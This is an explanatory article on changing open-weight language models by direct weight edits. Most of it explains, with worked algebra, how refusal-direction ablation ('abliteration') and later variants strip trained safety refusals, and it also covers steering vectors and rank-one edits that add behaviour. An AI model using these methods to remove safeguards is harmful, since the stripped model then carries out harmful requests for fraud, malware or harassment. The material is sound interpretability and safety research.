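# Changing open-weight language models by editing their weights without fine-tuning

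## What a person who holds a model's weights can change

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are arranged in matrices. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model computes. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. A recent example is Beam, which has 501.3 billion weights according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A holder is anyone with a copy of the weights, as distinct from the developer who trained them.

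A person who holds a model's weights can change its behavior by fine-tuning it or by editing the weights directly. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further, by gradient descent on examples or rewards. In a direct edit, the holder calculates the change to the weights without end-to-end gradient training. Holders use direct edits to remove a model's refusals, add a trait, or combine several models into one. These edits take little compute, but researchers disagree about how far they can replace fine-tuning.

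### What the weights compute

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Beam has 52 layers, and its vectors are 5,120 numbers long. The vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input.

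Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, each part reads the vector through a linear projection and adds its own result back in. They call the running total the residual stream. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes the step from one layer to the next as a sum, given here without the normalisation that precedes each part:

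$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}) + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}(h^{(l)})$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$, and $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after attention has added its share.

Only three kinds of matrix write to the stream: the embedding matrix, the output matrix of each attention part, and the output matrix of each feed-forward block. The rest read from it or do intermediate work. A model can still have thousands of matrices that write to the stream. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers hold many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. With 256 experts in each of 49 layers, it has 12,544 expert output matrices. Beam also normalises each write and rescales the stream as it grows, so the plain sum above is a simplification for this model.

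The additive design makes arithmetic on the weights promising. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so someone who controls the matrices that write to the stream has a good deal of control over what later layers can read. Oskin describes individual units in the feed-forward block. Each unit has one row of weights, which determines which inputs activate it, and one column, which it adds to the stream when activated. Someone editing these weights can therefore change when a unit writes to the stream and what it writes.

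An activation of 5,120 numbers is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and a direction is a unit vector in that space along which some concept or behaviour varies. The idea that models encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies on the weaker claim that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work, and does not defend the hypothesis as a universal law. The weaker claim is enough for weight editing.

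The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. If one set contains harmful requests and the other harmless ones, the result is the refusal direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers, whose methods for calculating a concept's representation range from a line of arithmetic to a large training run. Someone who has the direction can add it to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken the corresponding behaviour, and a direction used this way is called a steering vector.

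### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers set the weights in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's case. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write any number of characters. A base model does not consistently answer the people who prompt it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows one treating an instruction as a passage to continue.

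Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. Developers then use preference training or reinforcement learning to reward the answers they prefer. Marks and colleagues see post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can already simulate.

Most of what makes an assistant decline a request comes from this second stage, though safety examples can be a small share of the data. Reflection AI trained a separate "alignment teacher" for conduct. Safety examples made up 1.62% of that teacher's demonstration conversations and 0.18% of their tokens, and examples of the model's identity made up 0.48% of the conversations. Safety tasks then had a 5% weight in its reinforcement learning. The company used distillation to combine this teacher with another for coding and reasoning,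 training one model to reproduce what both do. In its report, the company calls this "merging", a term that usually refers to arithmetic on weights rather than training. The finished model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A small share of safety data does not prove that the resulting behaviour is shallow, since developers choose the examples for their effect and reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour many times.

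*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) traced one part of the assistant's character to a stage of training. Nguyen gave models a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, cut off just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability. Base models from three families came close to that, with one mild exception, while most post-trained models favoured the side that led to the harmless task. The developers of OLMo 3.1 published a copy of the model from each stage of training, so Nguyen could see where this bias appeared. It was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply with preference training. It never appeared in a sister model whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. The test measures a bias in prediction,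 not refusal, but the results link a preference for harmlessness to particular training data.

The Assistant character also has a location in activation space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded the average activation for each. The roles varied most along a line from ghosts, bards and tricksters to reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end. In the one model whose base version they could examine, nearly the same line existed before post-training. They conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region of this space but keeps it there only loosely. If that is right, the Assistant's stability depends on a position that adding a vector can shift, which makes that position a natural target for a weight edit.

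### From calculation to training

Fine-tuning repeats one cycle many times. The model processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the target. The computer then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each trainable weight moved slightly, and adjusts those weights to reduce the loss. The holder needs examples or a reward, enough memory for the gradients as well as the model, and computing time. The resources required vary enormously. Reflection AI ran its largest reinforcement learning stage on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is at the low end. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used a LoRA with 9.2 million trainable numbers on a model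 with 1.5 billion weights.

A direct edit needs no backward pass through the whole model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that removing refusal requires a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor, and changes only a few matrices. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for removing the refusal direction.) The editor does need a good guess about which part of the model produces the behaviour. Fine-tuning does not require that guess, because it uses the gradient to find the relevant weights.

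Edits differ in how much of a matrix's behaviour they can touch, and the measure of this is rank. Suppose an edit turns a matrix $W$ into $W + \Delta W$. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions along which it can move the matrix's output. A rank-one edit has the form $\Delta W = uv^{\top}$, so for an input $z$ it adds

$$\Delta W z = (v \cdot z)\,u$$

The addition always points along $u$, and only its size and sign depend on the input. A steering vector is simpler still, because it adds the same thing whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all these changes into one formula, in which $b$ is a constant that the layer adds and $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength:

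$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + m_1\Delta W)\,h_{\text{in}} + (b + m_2\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both the weight matrix $W$ and the bias $b$, LoRA changes $W$ by a low-rank amount, and steering changes only $b$. For a square matrix as wide as Beam's residual stream, an unrestricted change to $W$ has about 26 million free parameters, a rank-one change has 10,240, and a constant vector has 5,120. Xu and colleagues found that, on two mid-sized models, all three kinds of change shifted behaviour along curves of much the same shape as their strength increased.

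Editing and training differ by degree. Closed-form edits are at one end, because a formula gives the new weights directly. Oskin used this method to add an association to a small model, using one spare feed-forward unit and setting its row and column from the existing weights. The intended next token rose from 578th to first in the model's predictions, and the model's loss on other text increased by a quarter of one percent.

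In many edits used in practice, the formula leaves some settings open, so a program tries many values, scores each edited model's answers to test prompts and keeps the best model. This is optimisation by trial and error, without gradients. The holder can also drop the formula and optimise individual matrices. Young describes one such method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which fits a change to each chosen matrix so that its outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, while the latter stay the same. Young does not count this as fine-tuning, because each fit concerns one matrix's outputs and no gradient runs through the whole model. But the difference from training is the scope of the optimisation, so one could reasonably call it a kind of training.

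Gradient training of the whole model on its final output is at the far end of the range. A method can belong there even if it changes very few weights. Gröger and colleagues trained a "shift adapter", a single constant vector per layer, which has exactly the form of a steering vector. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models. Anyone who had these vectors could write them into the weights with one addition per layer, but they were found by training. The result shows how much a very small change can do, but not whether anyone could have calculated that change without training.

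Model merging, which combines the weights of two or more trained models by arithmetic, is hard to place on this scale. Averaging two models' weights, or adding a task vector (the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its starting point), requires no new training, but it relies on gradient-based training that someone has already done.

### Reaching a setting and finding it

A person who holds a model's weights can set them to any values without training, because they can overwrite any number in the file with any other. The weights that a month of fine-tuning would produce are just different numbers in a file of the same size, so the holder could enter them directly if they knew those values.

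It is much harder to say which settings a holder can find without training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, observe that there is almost no chance of guessing a capable model's billion weights from scratch, but they found much better odds close to pre-trained weights. When they added small random noise to models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, task scores improved more often in larger models. For models of up to 8 billion weights, they then generated many noisy copies, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. With the same training compute, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most of their comparisons.

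That is strong evidence that useful weight settings lie close to the original ones and that someone who holds the weights can find some of them without computing gradients. It is weaker evidence about what one edited model can do, because the main results come from 50 models voting, although a single copy did decently on some tasks. The copies were specialists that tended to get worse at other tasks as they got better at one, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The method also needs scored examples for choosing which copies to keep.

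Gröger and colleagues tested rules that pre-training could not have supplied. They trained models on an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, then cut each trained update down to the part that was the same for every input. This constant part kept 74% of the improvement on these two tasks, compared with 92% on rules the model could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input. The key to an arbitrary cipher has to come from outside the model, so a calculation that uses only the model's own weights and activations cannot supply it. Training gets such information from examples, merging gets it from another model, and Oskin specified the one association that Oskin's edit installed.

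Researchers hold four views on what a person with a model's weights can change. Some think trained restraint, especially refusal, has such a simple form that a person can remove it with one calculation. Others argue that a person can also write new behaviour into the weights or transfer it from another model. More sceptical researchers argue that edits only release what training has already left in the model. Some developers and defence researchers think they can partly control the outcome by training a model to resist editing.

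## The view that trained refusal can be removed by one calculation

The idea that one calculation can remove trained refusal came from a project that originally set out to trace the circuit behind refusal, meaning the individual neurons and attention heads that produce it. The researchers found a rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, so they began looking for a signal that those components might share. They posted their first results online in April 2024 as *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) released the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in June and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

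They hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that this feature puts the model into a refusing mode for the rest of its answer. If that is right, a model that cannot represent the feature should stop refusing, and a model given the feature artificially should refuse harmless requests. The team tested both predictions on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

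### Finding the direction

To find the feature, the team calculated each model's refusal direction $r$, the difference between its average activations on a harmful and a harmless set of instructions, scaled to length one:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were $(4, 6)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 2)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of an activation with $r$ measures how far it extends along $r$. This is $7.2$ for the harmful average and $2.2$ for the harmless one, so the harmful average lies five units further along $r$.

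Averaging works because the prompts in each set differ in subject and wording, and most of those differences cancel, leaving whatever consistently separates one set from the other. That could be refusal, but it could also be danger, hostility or the topics common in harmful prompts, and the calculation alone is not enough to determine which.

The method computes a difference at each layer, so it produces many candidates. The team tested them on a separate set of harmful instructions and kept the best one for each model. So "one calculation" describes the final edit better than the whole procedure, which includes a small search.

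The first report also plots the activations along the axes on which they vary most. Harmful and harmless instructions separated along the first axis alone, and beyond a certain layer that axis matched the difference of means. This shows only that the models distinguish the two kinds of instruction, although the report calls it strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. Showing that refusal depends on the direction requires changing the direction and measuring the effect on refusals.

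### Adding the direction and removing it

In the first test, the team gave the models 128 harmless instructions and raised the activations along $r$ to their average level on harmful instructions. In the two-dimensional example, adding $5r = (3, 4)$ to an activation at the harmless average $(1, 2)$ moves it to the harmful average, $(4, 6)$. The models then refused ordinary requests and gave ethical objections.

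The team did not find this surprising, since others had already steered models with directions. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which adding a "harmfulness" direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in one 13-billion-weight model. But the team's result still supports the hypothesis, because in this first version of the work they had chosen each direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals, which did not guarantee that adding it would cause them.

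In the second test, the team instead removed the direction at every layer and every token while the models answered 100 harmful instructions from ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment. Each answer received a refusal score, which recorded whether it contained a stock phrase such as an apology, and a safety score, which recorded whether a separate classifier model judged the content safe. The safety score matters because a model can drop the apology and still give a harmless or useless answer. Across the 13 models, removing the direction suppressed refusal and produced unsafe answers.

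Rimsky and colleagues had earlier steered models against refusal, which changed their answers to multiple-choice questions but not their refusals in open-ended conversation. Arditi and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning. Removing the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01, so fine-tuning could do only slightly better at most on this measure.

### Writing the removal into the weights

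The change described so far happens while the model runs, so someone has to modify the software that runs it. With a little algebra, they can make the same change in the weights instead.

Suppose that one part of the model is about to add a vector $c$ to the residual stream. To remove the direction, subtract the part of $c$ that lies along $r$:

$$c' = c - r\,(r^{\top}c)$$

If a layer's output is $(5, 10)$, then $r^{\top}c = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$. Subtracting $11 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8)$ from the output leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $r$ because $0.6 \times (-1.6) + 0.8 \times 1.2 = 0$.

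The vector $c$ itself comes from a matrix. If $z$ is the vector that enters the matrix $W$, then $c = Wz$, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$c' = Wz - r r^{\top} W z = (W - r r^{\top} W)\,z$$

Everything in the bracket is known before the model receives any input. The holder can therefore calculate it once and store the result in place of the original matrix:

$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

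To continue the example, let $z = (1, 1)$ and let $W$ be a matrix that turns it into $(5, 10)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & -4.8 \\ -2.4 & 3.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(-1.6, 1.2)$, the same vector as before. Both columns of $W'$ are at right angles to $r$, and its output is always a weighted sum of those columns, so the output has no component along $r$ for any input. The change to $W$ is the column $-r$ multiplied by the row $r^{\top}W$, which makes it a rank-one edit.

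To edit the whole model, the holder makes the same change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and to any constants that the model adds there. The stream begins with the embedding, which now has no component along $r$. The first layer therefore receives the same input as it would if the direction were removed at run time, and it adds a vector that also has no component along $r$. The same argument applies to each later layer. Apart from rounding, the edited model and the model with run-time removal give the same output for every prompt. Arditi and colleagues prove this result in an appendix, and it allows a finding about activations to be used to change a model permanently. The edited file is the same size as the original and runs on unmodified software, so people who download it get the altered behaviour without any extra steps.

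The equivalence assumes that nothing alters a matrix's output before it reaches the stream. Some models, including Beam, normalise each output first, and Young notes that part of the removed direction can then come back. Normalisation can multiply each number in a vector by a different factor. With factors of 2 and 1, for example, $(-1.6, 1.2)$ becomes $(-3.2, 1.2)$, whose component along $r$ is $-0.96$. The simple edit therefore only weakens the direction in these models.

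Arditi and colleagues also tested some of the edited models on a public benchmark in which a classifier judges whether an answer carries out the harmful request. Three Qwen models carried out 78% to 84% of the requests. Three Llama 2 models carried out only 4% to 23% with the developer's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that told them to avoid harmful content, and 61% to 80% without it. So the edit had removed the Llama models' own tendency to refuse, but they could still follow a written instruction to be careful. This doesn't hinder someone who holds the weights, because they decide what the system prompt contains.

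The team argued that publishing the method added no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that cheap fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo safety training, and for every model in the study, the developer had also released a base version with no safety training. By this reasoning, the edit made it easier for people with the weights to do something they could already do. Many people went on to use it, and a supervisor of the project later counted about 5,000 published models with "abliterated" in their names, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads.

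### Why so small an edit has so large an effect

In a model as wide as Beam, the edit removes only one dimension out of 5,120 from each matrix's output. If that output were spread equally across all directions, losing one would reduce its squared length by about 0.02%. Yet the edit changes the model's behaviour on requests that have almost nothing in common, such as a phishing email and a piece of harassment.

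The team explains this by hypothesising a bottleneck. Phishing requests and harassment probably activate different units in the earlier layers, which respond to different words and contexts. If all of those units write to the same direction, and later layers produce a refusal when the value along that direction is high, then deleting the direction stops all of them from triggering a refusal. Whoever holds the weights does not need to know how many units there are or how they work.

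Experiments that leave the weights unchanged give some independent support. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the removal test on four models with 200 harmful prompts and finds the same sharp rise in harmful answers. It then examines six kinds of jailbreak, which are ways of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. In most cases, all six lowered the activation of the same refusal feature. Jailbreaks devised in quite different ways thus seem to suppress one shared signal, as would be expected if refusal depended on a bottleneck. The paper treats that signal as a single point of failure and proposes training refusal into several independent pathways.

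The shared signal need not be the whole of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers sorted refusals into 11 groups and found that the directions for these groups differed. They then calculated one direction from a pool of prompts drawn from all 11, and removing it suppressed refusal across categories and models. For a holder who wants a model to stop refusing in general, a large common component is enough, even if each kind of refusal has something of its own besides. (Researchers still disagree about how many directions refusal involves, and about how often one is enough.)

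Trained refusal can have such a weak point because developers do not design its mechanism. They train the model on examples of refusal, and gradient descent settles on whatever change to the weights produces the right answers. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in base models, before any safety training. This suggests that the model already separates harmful text from harmless text, and that safety training mainly needs to connect that distinction to refusal.

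Other work suggests that the change is small. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that Jain and colleagues showed that safety fine-tuning alters the weights only slightly, in a way that groups unsafe inputs together in activation space. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that used pruning to trace a model's safety to about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. Ordinary safety training doesn't reward a model for having a backup route to refusal, because once one route gives the right answers on the training examples, a second would not lower the loss.

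### How deep safety training goes

These experiments are strong evidence that the direction affects whether a model refuses. In the 13 models, on the prompts tested, refusal fell when Arditi and colleagues removed the direction and rose when they added it. They also ruled out the possibility that the edit merely prevents a model from producing the usual phrases of refusal.

They do not show what the direction represents. The team calls it the refusal direction for convenience and says it might stand for harm, danger or something with no human name. Petrov, whose later work Young describes, compared harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics and found no direction that could be used to remove refusal. If that holds up more widely, the usual calculation may partly pick out subject matter. The edit would still work, but its success would be weaker evidence about where refusal is located.

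They also do not show that an edited model has lost its sense of what is harmful. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues which found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In that work, jailbreaks suppressed the refusal without changing the internal judgement of harm. A weight edit could likewise leave a model that still registers a request as harmful but no longer declines it. In that case, the link between judgement and behaviour is shallow, though the judgement itself may come from pre-training and be much deeper.

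Calling the training "shallow" can also mislead readers about how well it works in ordinary use. A restraint that depends on one signal can be quite reliable against people who can only type prompts, provided that the signal responds to most harmful requests. It becomes fragile when someone can edit the weights, because that person can delete the signal instead of searching for a prompt that avoids triggering it. The experiments measure how well refusal withstands weight edits and provide little evidence about how well it withstands prompts.

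A model that stops refusing does not always comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of a 9-billion-weight model into components and removes them separately. The model often stopped giving formal refusals and changed the subject instead. In one test, the model formally refused every harmful request before the removal. Afterward, it formally refused 75% of them, deflected 15% in softer terms, and did neither for only 10%. Each test removed only part of the direction, so the results do not contradict the much larger effects that Arditi and colleagues obtained by removing all of it. A count of stock refusal phrases can miss these deflections and make an edit look more successful than it is.

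There is much less evidence for the wider claim that *any* trained restraint might have such a simple form. Arditi and colleagues tested only refusal. Their first report leaves other trained behaviours for later work, but mentions one early sign from Anthropic, whose researchers suggested that "sleeper agent" behaviour, which a model shows only in response to a hidden trigger, may also depend on a single dimension. The team could not explain how a model computes the direction from the text of a request or how later layers turn it into a written refusal, and was unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models trained in new ways. Size alone does not seem to be the obstacle. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) covers 24 models with 0.6 billion to a trillion weights and finds that success in removing refusals in a particular field depended on the model, not on its size.

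### How later methods changed the calculation

Most later methods still remove a single direction but try to do less damage. The difference of means captures more than refusal, so deleting it can disturb behaviour that the holder wanted to keep. One remedy is to first subtract whatever the direction shares with the average harmless activation, or with directions that matter for the model's abilities and style, and remove only the rest. Other methods prevent the edit from affecting harmless inputs by using a constraint from knowledge editing, the study of how to change individual facts in a model. Young points out that if harmful and harmless inputs share directions, this constraint may also block the removal of refusal.

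Subtracting $r r^{\top}W$ also damages the model by changing the length of each row of $W$, and so the scale of the activations that later layers receive. Norm-preserving methods then restore the original row lengths, but stretching the rows by different amounts puts back a little of the direction that the subtraction removed, much as the normalising step does. There is little evidence that these refinements help. Young found the main variants described mostly in blog posts, and the two preprints on such refinements tested no model with more than 14 billion weights.

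Some tools also choose the direction and the strength of the edit by automated trial and error. In a 2025 comparison on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, Young found that this search took roughly 30 to 110 minutes per model, while one tool that made a single pass took about two minutes. Both approaches require very little computation compared with the training that produced the refusals.

Other researchers doubt that one direction captures everything and remove several. The algebra barely changes. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are directions at right angles to one another, the edit becomes

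$$W' = W - R R^{\top} W$$

and its rank can be as high as the number of directions. The methods differ in how they find them. Some compare activations prompt by prompt and take the main patterns in the differences, and others learn the directions by gradient descent. Piras and colleagues used self-organising maps, an older technique that represents a cloud of points by a small grid of typical ones. They proved that the difference of means is a special case of their approach, and reported that removing several of the resulting directions worked better than removing one. Each extra direction also takes away some of the model's capacity, so a holder has a reason to stop early. And a behaviour that varies along several directions may still depend mainly on one of them, so finding more does not prove that a holder has to remove more.

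The most recent methods specify a goal instead of searching for a direction. One of them, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, fits a separate change to each chosen matrix. Within the limit set by the rank of the change, it can act on any refusal mechanism that shows up in those matrices' outputs, whether or not the mechanism has a simple geometric form. A related approach uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, to make the whole distribution of activations on harmful requests resemble the distribution on harmless ones. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), a formula gives the transformation directly.

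These methods are more general but explain less. When deleting one known direction stops a model from refusing, researchers learn something about how the model refuses. When an optimiser finds a change that meets its target, the holder may learn only that such a change exists, and the change may work better on the prompts used to find it than on others. The optimising methods therefore add to the evidence that holders can remove refusal without fine-tuning, but they provide little support for the original claim that refusal is simple enough to remove with one subtraction.

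## The view that behaviour can be written into the weights as well as removed

Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the same direction they had removed to make the models comply with harmful ones. The algebra is not specific to refusal, and some researchers hold that a person with the weights can add behaviour as well as remove it, for example by making a model more truthful or less inclined to flatter. How much a person can add depends partly on what a fixed change to a matrix can do and partly on what the model already computes.

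### Steering vectors

Researchers usually calculate a steering vector as a difference of means, like the refusal direction, but between answers that show a trait and answers that lack it. While the model runs, modified software adds a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The push is the same for every token, whatever the task. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer2Edit* that this is a problem because a behaviour usually depends on a small part of the model, so a uniform push strong enough to change it also disturbs unrelated features. Run-time steering is also hard to combine with fast inference software, which is designed for a fixed sequence of computations.

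Someone who holds the weights and wants the change to last has to save it in the weight file. A layer's output step computes $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the input to the matrix $W$ and the bias $b$ is a constant added every time. Many recent open-weight models omit the bias.

### The general rank-one edit

Take any matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and add to it a column $u$ multiplied by a row $k^{\top}$. For an input $z$, the new output is

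$$W' = W + u k^{\top}, \qquad W'z = Wz + u\,(k^{\top}z) = Wz + (k \cdot z)\,u$$

For an input $z$, the edited matrix produces its original output plus $u$ scaled by the dot product $k \cdot z$. The vector $u$ therefore determines what the edit adds, and $k$ determines which inputs trigger it.

Let $u = (0, 1)$, $k = (2, 0)$ and $z = (3, 1)$, and let $W$ again be the matrix that multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by 10:

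$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 2 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original matrix turns $z$ into $(15, 10)$. Since $k \cdot z = 6$, the edited matrix gives $(15, 16)$, six units further along $u$. For the input $(0, 1)$, the dot product is zero and the output stays at $(0, 10)$. For $(-3, 1)$, the dot product is $-6$, and the edit moves the output in the wrong direction, from $(-15, 10)$ to $(-15, 4)$. A linear edit has no threshold, so if the feature that $k$ measures can be negative, the edit produces the opposite of the intended behaviour on those inputs.

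Directional ablation is the case in which $u = -r$ and $k = W^{\top}r$:

$$W + u k^{\top} = W - r\,(W^{\top}r)^{\top} = W - r r^{\top} W$$

Here $k \cdot z$ equals $r^{\top}Wz$, the amount that the matrix was about to write along $r$, and the edit subtracts exactly that amount. Replacing the factor $-1$ with an adjustable number $\beta$ gives a dial:

$$W' = W + \beta\, r r^{\top} W, \qquad r^{\top}W'z = (1 + \beta)\, r^{\top}Wz$$

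At $\beta = -1$ the component along $r$ disappears, at $\beta = 1$ it doubles, and below $-1$ it changes sign. With $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the output $(5, 10)$ has a component of 11. Doubling it gives $(11.6, 18.8)$, whose component is 22. But the output $(8, -6)$ has no component along $r$, so no value of $\beta$ changes it.

Amplification cannot create an absent signal because it only multiplies what the matrix already writes along the direction. If the signal is faint, amplification strengthens any noise along that direction as well.

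A free choice of $k$ loosens this limit. The holder can make a matrix write along $u$ in response to something that previously had no such effect, which is roughly how Oskin's installed association works. The input still limits the edit, because no choice of $k$ can separate two kinds of text that produce the same $z$. A rank-one edit can connect a signal the model already computes to an output that later layers already use. This goes well beyond scaling an existing response, but it doesn't teach the model to compute a new signal.

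### Constant pushes and the bias

Papers can seem to disagree about whether a steering vector can go into the weights, but both positions make sense once one separates the matrix from the bias. Sun and colleagues treat steering as a run-time operation and derive a different, input-dependent edit to replace it. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, fold steering into the weights exactly.

No edit to the matrix alone can reproduce a steering vector exactly on all inputs. A steering vector adds the same non-zero vector $\alpha v$ for every input, but any edit $\Delta W$ adds nothing when the input is zero. Changing the bias from $b$ to $b + \alpha v$ does work, because it adds $\alpha v$ every time, as the run-time software did. If the model has no bias, the holder can add one. This takes only one extra number per dimension of the stream, but the file no longer has its original shape and the software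 has to support the new entry.

An edit to a matrix can also add a constant vector when the matrix's inputs have something in common. If the first number of every input $z$ were 3, then $k = (1/3, 0)$ would give $k \cdot z = 1$, and the edit $uk^{\top}$ would add $u$ every time. Real activations are less regular, so the added vector is only approximately constant.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, used both routes. They wanted to replace an instruction in the prompt with a permanent change to the model. Earlier work by Dherin and colleagues had proved that, within one transformer block, an instruction has exactly the same effect as a change to the bias plus a rank-one change to a matrix. The catch is that the required change differs for every token. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore looked for the single change that came closest across many examples.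 With $\delta_i$ as the difference that the instruction makes to the attention output on example $i$, the best constant in the least-squares sense is the average:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

This gives some justification for the difference of means, which researchers had mostly adopted because it worked. The best matrix change is a sum of rank-one updates, found by solving a second least-squares problem. The program calculates both layer by layer, applies a fraction of the change, and repeats with new examples. This is a form of optimisation, though it doesn't backpropagate a gradient through the whole model.

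The team tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights. On adding and multiplying short lists of numbers, the edited model scored 100% without the instruction, the same as the original model with it. In rewriting toxic sentences politely, the edited model reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, against 6.7% for the original with the instruction, although its paraphrases matched the reference versions less closely. The edited model came close to the instructed original on translation from French (92.7% against 97.4%) but fell well short on naming countries' capitals (47.6% against 79.0%).

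In the last test, the instruction was a dictionary of invented pairs, and the team put the constant part into a matrix instead of the bias. The edited model recalled 91% of a 32-entry dictionary and all of a four-entry one. Pre-training could not have supplied these pairs, so the edit wrote in new information. However, accuracy fell substantially when the questions followed a different template from the examples. All the tests used one small model and short answers, so it would be rash to infer that someone with the weights could install a long body of knowledge in the same way.

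### Steering that depends on the input

Zhu and Khalili wanted a push that adapts to each activation and still costs nothing at run time. They start with a probe, a small classifier that scores an activation $x$ for some concept. A linear probe scores it with a weighted sum. The direction that raises the score fastest is then the same everywhere, so steering along it is a constant push. A quadratic probe can draw a curved boundary between the two classes:

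$$f(x) = x^{\top}Px + w^{\top}x + c$$

The gradient of this score is $2Px + w$, which changes with $x$. Moving the activation along it gives

$$x' = x + \alpha(2Px + w) = (I + 2\alpha P)\,x + \alpha w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant. If $x$ itself came from $Wz + b$, the holder can substitute and store the result:

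$$W' = (I + 2\alpha P)\,W, \qquad b' = (I + 2\alpha P)\,b + \alpha w$$

Directional ablation and the steering vector are both special cases. Setting $2\alpha P = -rr^{\top}$ and $w = 0$ gives ablation, and setting $P = 0$ gives the steering vector, a constant shift that goes entirely into the bias.

Zhu and Khalili also prove a limit on exact folding. If the probe is smooth and the push follows its gradient, the push is affine, and so can be folded exactly, only when the probe is a polynomial of degree two or less. The push from any other smooth probe has to be computed again for every token. In their tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), quadratic steering matched or improved on constant steering and kept the model's general usefulness. The probe has to be fitted to labelled activations, but the language model itself needs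 no gradient training. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, $P$ would hold almost 17 million numbers, so Zhu and Khalili restrict it to a low rank.

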